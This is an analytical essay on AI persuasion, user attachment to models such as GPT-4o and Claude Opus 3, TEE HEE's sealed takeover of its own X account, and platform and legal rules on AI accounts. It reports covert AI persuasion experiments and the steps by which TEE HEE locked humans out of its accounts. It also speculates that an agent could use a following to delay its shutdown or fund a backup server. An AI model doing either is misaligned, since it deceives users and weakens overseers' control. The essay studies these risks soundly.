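Researchers can test how much an advocate's identity matters by having a language model write every reply and varying whom people believe they are talking to. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought its positions were fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with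 it.

The Zurich accounts might therefore have done as well, or better, without pretending to be human. But exercise times are a mild subject, and people can have a view on them without having suffered. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the result in its title for public policy messages that relied on evidence and expert reasoning. The researchers cautioned that labels might affect more personal, human-sounding messages differently, and many of the Zurich replies were of that kind.

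When an AI argues from evidence, the amount of evidence seems to matter more than who is speaking. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports on two large studies, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The chatbots changed political views by supplying many factual claims, some of them false, rather than by tailoring arguments to the listener. This fits the tiny benefit of personalisation found in Zurich. An AI can also persuade people without hiding what it is, as the openly identified AI did in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

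*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is the most demanding test, comparing AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AI moved people's views about five points further than the experts did in nearly 20,000 conversations. AI also got people to give more money to charity. The experts had prepared and had incentives to do well, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The effects on people's views shrank considerably within months, for both AI and humans, and the effect on donations had disappeared by the follow-up. An advocate who wants a lasting result therefore has to talk to people again, and people are more likely to agree to that if they remember the advocate kindly.

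Long acquaintance with an AI may persuade people less than argument does. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that two months of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions. By contrast, Tadepalli reports that AIs that talked with voters before recent American, Canadian and Polish elections had effects several times larger than those of typical political ads. An operator who wants to influence users might therefore do better to have a familiar assistant argue openly than to slant it quietly.

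The best evidence that an AI's reputation matters comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but not human ones. This happened even though 94% of the people with an AI adviser correctly identified it as one. Human advisers were least successful when they argued for false claims they didn't believe, while the advantage of arguing for the truth was less clear for AI. An agent could therefore earn trust through months of good advice and then use that trust to promote something false, much as the impatient agent in *Tempting the Agent* stays honest until enough money is at stake.

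*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which telling people that an AI had written a text lowered their trust. A text may still persuade readers who trust its source less, for example by giving them a statistic they hadn't heard before.

All these experiments recruited people to take part in a conversation, but getting people to take part is the difficult step for a real campaign. Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared outside them, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that it is harder to turn into real influence. The Zurich experiment is a partial exception, and it also suggests that successful covert persuasion could go unnoticed for months. But the posters on r/changemyview had asked strangers to argue with them, and Rathbun gained its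 readers through a quarrel and the news coverage that followed. A known name or a list of subscribers helps most when an agent has no such opening and must first get people to read its messages.

This is a problem for a power penalty based on an agent's standing. Suppose an agent uses only facts to talk a thousand voters out of supporting a new bypass, and none of them remembers its name, nor can it contact them again. The agent is hardly more able to persuade them about anything else than if it had done nothing, so its penalty would be close to zero even if it had decided the vote.

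## GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3: when users resist a model's withdrawal

Users may campaign to keep a model running, as thousands of people did for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 also had devoted users when the company retired it in January 2026. Neither company had set its model to recruit supporters, so the two withdrawals are direct evidence of how an unplanned following can affect a decision to switch an AI off.

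### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, without a transition period (Willison, 2025). The older models disappeared as soon as a consumer account received GPT-5, and existing chats with GPT-4o opened in the new model.

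Angry users filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 8 August he promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. Within days it was available by default to all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People on the free plan still got only GPT-5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that Altman was uneasy about some users' attachment to particular models, which seemed to him stronger than attachment to earlier technology.

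### What 1,482 posts show

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes many of the people who protested GPT-4o's withdrawal in August 2025 as having a parasocial bond with the model. A parasocial bond is an audience's one-sided attachment to a public figure or character, such as a viewer's fondness for a newsreader. The term fits a chatbot imperfectly because GPT-4o, unlike a newsreader, answered its users.

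Lai collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two coders checked every post for ten features, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it to get work done. They agreed on 95% of these decisions, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most posts lacked most features. Measures that correct for chance gave a score of about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lai prefers another measure, which gave 0.93, because the usual corrections produce low scores when features are rare.

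About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment and 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built GPT-4o into their work. About 6% showed both. One user described the model as a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal as a huge blow.

But dependence at work was probably rarer than 13%. In Lai's counts, the coders agreed on a productivity benefit in only 55 posts, or 3.7%. Most of the other posts in this group seem to come from a coded feature called "personal relevance", which covers users who felt valued, confident or understood. Those feelings are arguably closer to attachment than to disrupted work. The 27% also depends on definitions, since the coders marked 33% of all posts as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool.

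Lai then tested whether losing the choice of model had turned private complaints into collective protest. A program searched each post for words about lost choice, about rights ("consent", "democracy") and about grief or friendship.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Used the language of rights | Used the language of grief or friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
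| Explicitly ("can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion ("forced") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai concluded that the forced removal was a key catalyst for the protest, while cautioning that the figures show an association, not a cause. The association is also fragile, because the 51.6% amounts to 16 posts and people who write that a company forced something on them are likely to mention rights too. One of Lai's example phrases for coercion, "removed without consent", contains a word that also appears in the examples of rights language. The program also found only about 12% of the posts that human coders had marked as describing an explicit or coercive loss of choice.

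The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. Everyone in the sample had used a campaign hashtag, so the 27% figure doesn't show how common attachment was among ChatGPT users in general. People also write differently for an audience, and some may have exaggerated their grief to get OpenAI's attention.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, and runs to the end of March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts into categories. The published checks against a human reader cover only 200 posts, so the percentages are provisional. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common was personal attachment, with 37% mentioning trust or a continuing relationship. The model's style or the quality of its answers came up in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equal replacement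 in 28%. A post could count towards two of these.

### Attachment to one particular model

In the earlier cases, people seldom seemed to care which model they were dealing with. The AI Village's donors hardly reacted when the organisers replaced agents, and Lyzr's investors accepted a new agent under a new name. GPT-4o's users reacted within hours, even though OpenAI had changed only the model and kept the app, their accounts and their old conversations. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

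These users could have tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Lai cites Jaime Banks's study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users recreated their companions and others mourned them as if they had died. #keep4o users showed little interest in moving, and only about 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people trying to make their own replacements shortly before the final retirement, so at least some of them thought the character could survive a move.

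In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o also complained that another model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models for part of a conversation as a safety measure. The complaints suggest that some users could tell the models apart by their replies, but they are weaker evidence than a blind test. OpenAI had announced the switching on 2 September, so users who knew about it could blame it for a disappointing answer.

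The name "GPT-4o" also covered several versions. In March 2025 OpenAI told developers that its API, which lets other companies' software use a model, offered the version then running in ChatGPT. The following month it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. On 17 February 2026 it removed the ChatGPT version from the API, and according to Wu, the newest fixed version left there dated from November 2024. Anyone who then paid for API access to talk to GPT-4o again would therefore have used an older version than the one OpenAI had just removed.

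### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now had more of the warmth and creative ability that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Campaigners revived a petition begun in April 2025, months before the first removal, and it passed 20,000 signatures. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how they posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and filled the comments of Altman's live broadcasts. In a separate petition, campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing that the system had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all.

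GPT-4o's share of users is considerably larger when only paying users, who had the option of choosing it, are counted. If 500 million people use ChatGPT on a given day and 5% of them pay, half a million people choosing GPT-4o would be 0.1% of all users but 2% of paying users. Even 2% is a small minority, however, and OpenAI retired the model on schedule. It announced the removal 15 days ahead, which was rather short given that Altman had promised "plenty of notice".

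### Did the following constrain OpenAI?

Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that a backlash over GPT-5's colder persona had forced OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. The August reversal has several other explanations.

The part of the system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer was broken for much of launch day and made the model seem "way dumber", as Altman put it in a post that Willison reproduced. This fault can't fully explain users' resistance, because Altman said GPT-5 would seem smarter from 8 August, and OpenAI still made GPT-4o a default option for paying users four days later.

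Users also had no time to prepare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that the change broke carefully built workflows and that some people cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Someone who had spent months refining instructions for GPT-4o could want it back without feeling any affection for it. According to OpenAI, some paying users needed more time to move their work and also preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

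Lost subscriptions are partly an alternative to attachment as an explanation for OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o, and partly the means by which attachment influenced that decision. A devoted user who cancels costs OpenAI as much as one who cancels over a broken workflow. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users, which suggests that it was thinking about revenue, but this doesn't show why those users had threatened to leave.

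The February retirement is a better test. According to Wu, posting under #keep4o peaked around that date, so OpenAI gave way to the smaller protest in August but not to the larger one in February. In August it had withdrawn the model that most of its users had been using the day before. By February nearly all of them had moved on, and losing the rest would have cost OpenAI little revenue. It had also given notice this time and had a working replacement.

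Lawsuits also gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw GPT-4o, even if its remaining users were willing to pay. Several families sued the company from August 2025, and in November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users during long conversations. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits.

GPT-4o's following therefore seems to have kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months, but did not prevent its retirement. It may have had a longer-lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI said that users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and more settings for warmth.

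*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The model can have this influence without intending to. GPT-4o had no mailing list and could speak only to people who had opened a chat. It is unknown whether it encouraged any of them to protest, because Lai and Wu studied public posts, not private conversations. But an agent can pursue almost any goal better while it is running, so users who delay its shutdown increase its power even if they would never do what it asked. A power penalty with a long enough time horizon would count that delay.

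A following can also hinder corrections short of shutdown. In Wu's study, 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including the practice of switching sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI was able to keep that practice because it controlled the model, the app, the accounts and the conversation history.

### Where the campaign stands in late 2026

On 28 February 2026 more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, while a petition asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o for non-commercial research had 472.

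The campaigners' demands have become more modest. At first they wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them if it wasn't ready to publish. In October a long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI make it a policy to release the weights of all its retired models, without the training data or methods. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not replied.

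If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and OpenAI would permanently lose the ability to withdraw it, just as no vendor could withdraw the open model behind Truth Terminal. The coalition argues that publication would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But those ratings don't cover emotional dependence, the subject of the lawsuits.

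API access is also due to end. After the February retirement, OpenAI told users in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the models would remain available through the API. It then scheduled the original May 2024 version for removal on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o will be removed from the API entirely on 14 January 2027.

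Another group of users has begun a similar campaign about ChatGPT's voices. OpenAI announced on 10 November that it would retire Standard Voice Mode on 11 December, and *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep it as an option alongside its replacement. The petition describes the temperament of each of the nine voices, calling Cove "composed and direct", for example. People can evidently grow attached to a model's voice as well as to the model itself.

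### Why Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to all paying users of its Claude app and to developers who ask for it. Requests to a retired model normally fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains why it went further with this model. Withdrawing a model is a loss to the users who value it, and it limits research. Anthropic also thinks withdrawal may pose AI safety risks, presumably because a model that expects to be shut down has a reason to resist. The company is unsure whether its models have interests that deserve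 moral consideration, so it wants to respect their preferences where it can do so without much difficulty.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because the model was interesting to study and partly because many people loved it, "both inside and outside Anthropic". Opus 3's following may therefore have affected this decision more than the #keep4o campaign affected OpenAI's, even without a large public protest. Some of the model's admirers worked at Anthropic, which could switch it off, whereas at least one member of OpenAI's technical staff openly opposed GPT-4o, calling it "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it would die soon.

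Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, and it has not promised to keep others available as it has Claude Opus 3. Users of a later model could reasonably ask why theirs is treated differently. A company that makes an exception for one popular model may find the next retirement harder to defend, even if it treats both models' weights the same way.

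### A newsletter for a retired model

In its retirement interviews, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside ordinary conversations. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The result was Claude's Corner, a newsletter on Substack.

Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* treated the newsletter's launch as something of a joke. The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic's Retired AI Has a Blog. You Should Be Sceptical* (2026) objected that presenting the newsletter as a heartfelt retirement project made a complicated matter look simple.

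Anthropic's own account gives good grounds for scepticism. The blog was the company's idea, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept many suggestions with enthusiasm. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. Asking the same question in fifty different ways, with silence as an option, would give better evidence of a stable preference. The blog also gave Anthropic favourable publicity, whatever its motives.

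This arrangement shows unusually clearly how readers can be attached to a model while its developer controls what they receive from it. Subscribers come to read Opus 3, but Anthropic's staff review each essay and post it by hand. They have promised not to edit the essays and to veto one only for a strong reason. They still decide which prompts the model receives and whether it sees its earlier essays or the news, and these choices can change what it writes without any editing. Readers would have difficulty noticing if a newer model wrote next week's essay in the same style.

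Every appeal to readers has to pass through a member of staff, so Opus 3 has little chance to use its readership for ends that Anthropic hasn't set. But Anthropic's promise of restraint could become awkward if Opus 3 wrote an essay urging readers to oppose another model's retirement. Anthropic would have to publish opposition to its own decision or suppress the essay, and suppressing it would look worse the more readers the newsletter had. Anthropic tried to limit this problem by stating that the model doesn't speak for the company.

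Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months, until about the end of May 2026. It is unclear whether the essays continued after that or how many of the early subscribers were still reading them. That number would be a useful measure of attachment, since people who are still reading after thirty essays probably value what Opus 3 writes, while many early readers will have been curious about a retired model.

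## Accounts only an AI can open, and the rules on who may hold one

Anthropic's staff post each of Claude Opus 3's essays by hand. By contrast, in October 2024 a group of programmers tried to give a bot called TEE HEE sole access to its own X account. Most of the rules that now apply to such accounts conflict with this arrangement because they require a person or company to be responsible for what an automated account does.

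### How TEE HEE's builders locked themselves out

TEE HEE's builders came from Nous Research, which develops open AI models, and from two other groups, Flashbots and Teleport. They wanted to remove the doubt about Truth Terminal, whose followers couldn't tell how much its operator was doing. They called this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

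The bot's name refers to their solution, a trusted execution environment, or TEE. This is a sealed area of a computer where a program runs without anyone else being able to read or change what it is doing. Phones use one to protect fingerprint checks, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The hardware can also produce a signed certificate of which program is running, a process called remote attestation. The certificate contains a hash, a short code that is calculated from the program and changes if anyone alters it. An outsider can calculate the hash of the published program and check that it matches the one in the certificate.

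The sealed program took over the accounts in four steps:

1. The builders gave it the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that only it knew.
2. It logged in to X through an automated browser, set a new password there and linked the X account to that mailbox. It also removed any phone number, connected app or open session through which a human could get back in.
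3. The hardware issued a certificate that included the X account's name, as evidence that the takeover had happened.
4. The program obtained permission to post through X's official software interface, and then posted every 30 minutes.

The cryptocurrency wallet was simpler, because the program could create the private key itself and never reveal it.

The certificate proved less than the builders' phrase "truly autonomous" suggests. The language model that wrote the posts ran outside the sealed machine. The program requested the text of the posts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the builders acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to do so faithfully. So only a fairly simple program had custody of the account, and it would have kept the account even if a different model had started writing the posts. The builders had also written that program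 and could give it any instructions they liked before sealing it.

Several other parties could still interfere:

| What TEE HEE relied on | Who could interfere |
|---|---|
| The X account | X, by suspending it |
| The mailbox for resetting the password | The email provider |
| The text of the posts | OpenRouter and the companies running the models |
| The sealed machine | The builders, by switching it off |
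| The certificate | Intel, whose signature vouches for the hardware |

The checks were also incomplete. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, a blog post by a company whose software ran the sealed machine, says that outsiders could not yet rebuild all of that software exactly. It also claims that even a hacker with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the bot. Researchers undermined that claim in October 2025 when they published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel's sealed machines, including the type that TEE HEE used. Anyone who relies on such a machine therefore has to consider who can physically reach it. Renting one from a large cloud company helps, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, customers of Microsoft's cloud then have to trust Microsoft's signature instead of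 checking the hardware's own.

### A coin in half an hour and an end after seven days

Sealing the password did not stop strangers from making money out of the bot's fame. According to Phala's timeline, the builders announced TEE HEE at 4:11 pm on 29 October 2024, and someone created a memecoin called TEE 34 minutes later. The coin reached a paper value of $45 million. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* reports that it passed 40 million within six hours. The builders said the bot had no connection with any coin. Phala argued that the certificate confirmed this, but the certificate could only show what the sealed program did, not who bought the coin.

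The builders had planned from the start to end the bot's sole control on 5 November, seven days after the launch. The program was due to print its passwords to a log that day so that a human could recover the account or pass it to another AI. It is unclear whether this went smoothly or how many followers the bot had by then.

The builders of these agents decided who would control the accounts. Ayrey kept Truth Terminal's passwords, while TEE HEE's builders gave theirs up for a week. The hardware TEE HEE used can also restrict what someone does with a borrowed human account. *Using TEEs for Social* (2024) describes a stunt by Azuki, a collection of digital artworks, in which a fan could post once from the account of a popular character called Bobu. X's permissions would have allowed any number of posts, but the sealed program allowed only one. Teleport offers a general tool for this. Its links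 let someone post once from an account, after a language model has checked the post against the owner's policy, such as "only allow posts about cute cats". A charity could use this approach to let an agent thank donors from the charity's account but not appeal for another cause.

Owning a wallet also doesn't make an AI independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of autonomy, an AI's ability to make its own decisions and a program's ability to keep running regardless of what anyone else wants. A wallet provides neither, and an operator can still switch off the server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) nevertheless argues that agents could soon pay for their own operation without human involvement. A following would be especially useful to such an agent because followers' gifts could pay for a backup server before anyone shut down the first.

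Xu, who wants agents to have identities without human sponsors, argues that people cannot oversee millions of agents by hand. This is a good objection to requiring a human to approve every message, but a weaker one to requiring a sponsor, who might only have to answer complaints and be able to shut the agent off.

### What X requires of automated accounts

X now requires such a sponsor. In its guidance, X tells developers to put an "Automated" label on a bot's profile, name its operator in the bio and link it to an account that a human manages. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make account holders responsible for whatever automated software does with their accounts. Anyone who wants to run a bot that writes replies with AI needs X's written approval first.

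Since August 2026, X has also offered businesses a type of bot account that no AI could take over in the way TEE HEE did. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of a coffee bar whose bot takes orders by private message. According to X, these accounts have no password or login and carry the label "Automated by @owner". Software can act as the bot only with a token, a long secret code. X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* adds that the owner's project can replace or cancel the token. Even if the bot sealed its token inside a TEE, the owner could cancel that token and issue another.

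TEE HEE would have trouble on X today. It took over its account by running X's website through an automated browser, which can now lead to permanent suspension. It might also have to prove that it was human. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that X asks the holders of suspicious accounts for a selfie video, a face scan or a fingerprint, and will soon let them wave a hand at the camera instead. An agent with sole custody of an account has no body to present, but a willing person could pass the check on its behalf. Passing therefore doesn't show that the person who was checked controls the account.

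These rules mainly govern custody. They affect attachment only because the label and bio tell followers who is behind the bot. They also limit what an agent can do with a following. X lets a bot send private messages only to people who have asked for them, and following the bot doesn't count as asking. A fundraising agent with 10,000 followers can publish an appeal, but it can't write to each of them as it could to a mailing list.

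Enforcement is uneven. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) describes X's July purge of accounts that posted automated replies. But Hutchinson cites reports that X's bot problem has worsened since Elon Musk bought the company and promised to get rid of bots. X's *About automated account labels* presents the label as a way for bots to identify themselves, so it helps only when operators are willing to use it.

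### Duties to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act, and Fadilpašić (2026) warned small businesses in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* not to assume the delay covered Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marks on content from systems already on the market. It ended on 2 December 2026, so the whole article is now in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

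Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that negotiates, buys things or handles correspondence should disclose that it is an AI and also name the person or organisation it acts for. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". An email headed "Robin is an AI that writes on behalf of the hospice" should therefore comply, but "Robin, your hospice assistant" would not.

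The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI. When the guidelines were still a draft, Conventus Law pointed out that the AI Act itself never uses the word "agent". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A vendor could argue in court that its agent only has to reveal that it is an AI.

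The guidelines also make an exception that could matter to a small charity. Article 50's duty to inform doesn't apply if staff properly review an AI's drafts and send them as the donor's main correspondents, because the AI then isn't interacting directly with the donor. Merely having a human who could step in isn't enough. When the exception applies, the donor will probably become attached to the member of staff.

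California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity to deceive them into a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses that it is a bot doesn't break the law. A gift to a hospice is probably not a commercial transaction, so a fundraising bot that posed as a human might not break this law, though it might still break general fraud law. The bot law would cover a bot that posed as a nurse to win votes for a hospital tax.

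Neither law governs custody, but both could affect attachment, since someone who knows that Robin is an AI acting for a hospice may direct more of their trust to the hospice. Disclosure doesn't prevent people from growing attached to an AI, though. GPT-4o's users knew they were talking to an AI, and the AI Village's donors wrote affectionate messages to agents that had introduced themselves as AI. Disclosure also doesn't tell people which model they are dealing with. Under the guidelines, a hospice could put a new model behind the name Robin and still meet its duty by repeating the same notice.

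The guidelines suggest that agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's planned digital wallets. These credentials can record whom an agent represents and what it may do. They would tie the agent to its principal, whereas an ERC-8004 token can pass to a new owner along with the agent's reputation.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, and some people have proposed the same status for AI systems. Idaho ruled this out in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to things such as rivers or animals. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from holding title to property, including financial accounts, and from serving as company directors.

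These laws prevent an agent from legally owning its mailbox, followers or money. If a court in one of these states applied the test from Gutman's case, which is based on who owned an account when it was created, it would have to name a human or an organisation as the owner, even if the agent had opened the account by itself. The owner would usually be whoever deployed the agent, though no court seems to have decided such a case.

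But legal ownership of an account doesn't guarantee access to it. A judge in Utah could rule that the builders of a sealed bot own its account, and they still wouldn't know the password. The laws also don't prevent humans from holding assets for an agent's benefit, as Truth Terminal's foundation does. Nor do they stop donors from growing fond of Robin, whether or not it can sign contracts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

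Developers can also try to influence how a model acts when it could gain power. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic asks them not to gain or keep power in ways their principals haven't authorised, and not to undermine humans' ability to correct them or shut them down. It also hopes they will refuse power they shouldn't have. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the company's models from pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown or collecting computing power, data, credentials or other resources for their own sake.

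A model that followed either document would not change the password on a charity's mailbox to keep the staff out. OpenAI's rule on data would also bar it from copying a donor list for later use, unless the task required the copy. But a model's good behaviour wouldn't have been enough to return a sealed account like TEE HEE's to its owners, because the model could hand over the password only if the sealed program included a way to do so.

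The documents also cover attachment, mostly to protect users. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about them having other people to turn to. The Model Spec similarly discourages OpenAI's models from fostering isolation or emotional dependence. These passages are meant to protect people like a lonely widow who writes to Robin every evening.

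They offer much less protection against an ordinary following. If a hospice tells Robin to build warm relationships with a thousand donors, Robin's influence is authorised and part of the task. When Robin goes, 300 of those donors could leave with it even if none of them depended on it in an unhealthy way. These are also descriptions of how a company wants its models to behave, and training achieves that behaviour only imperfectly. They don't apply to other developers' models, such as the Llama model behind Truth Terminal.

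### A charity that obeys every rule and still loses its donors

Suppose the hospice has done everything right. It owns the X account, the mailbox and the donor database. Robin's profile carries the automated label and names the hospice, and Robin begins each email by stating that it is an AI. Robin has never tried to gain influence for itself. It has 1,000 donors who each give $50 a year, and many begin their replies with "Dear Robin".

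The vendor then withdraws the model, and the hospice introduces a new agent called Ash. The hospice still has all 1,000 addresses and can write to them that afternoon. If 300 donors cared mainly about Robin and stop giving, the hospice loses $15,000 a year. No regulator or court can help, because nobody broke a rule or took anything that belonged to the hospice.

OpenAI lost subscribers in much the same way when it removed GPT-4o, even though it controlled everything the model's users depended on. Whoever has secure custody of an account can decide who writes to its contacts, but can't ensure that those contacts will want to hear from the next writer.

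### Ways to keep donors when the agent changes

The hospice could take several precautions. Most of the evidence for them involves human staff or other kinds of AI service, so their effect on an AI fundraiser's donors is largely guesswork.

The simplest option is to write in the institution's name, for instance as "the hospice donor team". Palmatier's research on salespeople supports this, because customers gave their loyalty to whoever seemed to be providing the benefit. But a personal name can also be effective, as it was in text-message reminders that named the borrower's bank manager. A charity that gives up a personal name such as Robin may therefore raise less from its donors now but keep more of them later.

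The hospice could compromise by treating Robin as a character it owns, like a mascot, and keeping the name when the model changes. Donors attached to the persona would then have no reason to leave. This won't work for people attached to a particular model's manner, as some GPT-4o users were. Hiding the change could also backfire, so the hospice would do better to tell donors from the start that the software behind Robin will change from time to time.

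Shared contact records have the best evidence behind them, although they mostly solve a different problem. If every message goes into the hospice's database, Ash will know that the widow's husband died in March and that she dislikes phone calls. This should prevent some of the losses that firms suffer when a new sales representative doesn't know the customers. But the records help only if the new agent reads them, and the AI Village's agents seldom went back to theirs. Records also can't transfer a donor's affection from Robin to Ash, and a donor who told Robin about a bereavement may even be upset to find that Ash already knows.

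Introducing donors to human staff would give them a second reason to stay. Universities that use AI donor officers already pass promising donors on to people, but they have not published figures on how many of those donors stay when the AI changes. In the Chinese debt-collection experiment, human callers made up most of the shortfall left by AI callers, though the parallel is rough because borrowers, unlike donors, owe the money.

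Introductions also take time. Suppose a member of staff phones each of Robin's 1,000 donors for ten minutes, at $30 an hour. The calls take 167 hours and cost $5,000, so the hospice must save 100 of the 300 loyal donors to recover the cost within a year. If it calls only the 400 donors who have ever replied to Robin, and these include all 300, the cost falls to $2,000 and it needs to save only 40. The hospice should introduce donors to at least two people, in case one leaves.

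Rotating agents would prevent donors from getting to know any one of them too well. The Chinese lender rotated its human callers, and they still did better than machines. But a debt collector needs only a payment, while a fundraiser hopes for a relationship that lasts for years. If the charity switches models but keeps the name Robin, donors will be less attached to any one model but may become more attached to Robin. To weaken both attachments, the charity would have to change the name too, and donors might tire of meeting a new correspondent every year.

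Giving people notice before a replacement is considerate, but it is unclear whether it stops them from leaving. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's second removal. That removal drew a larger protest than the first, but it was also final, and the campaigners were better organised by then. Notice gives users time to prepare and to campaign against the decision. For a charity, the notice it gets from its vendor may matter more than the notice it gives its donors. One full-time employee would need over four weeks to make those 1,000 calls, so two weeks' notice would be too short.

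The hospice could test these precautions before it depends on them. It could hand 100 randomly chosen donors to Ash a year early and leave the other 900 with Robin. If 40 of the 100 stop giving, compared with 10% of the rest, then about 30 of them probably left because of the change. Losing those 30 would cost the hospice about $1,500 a year, which suggests that moving all 1,000 donors at once could cost it about $15,000 a year. It could then try an introduction or a longer notice period with the next hundred.
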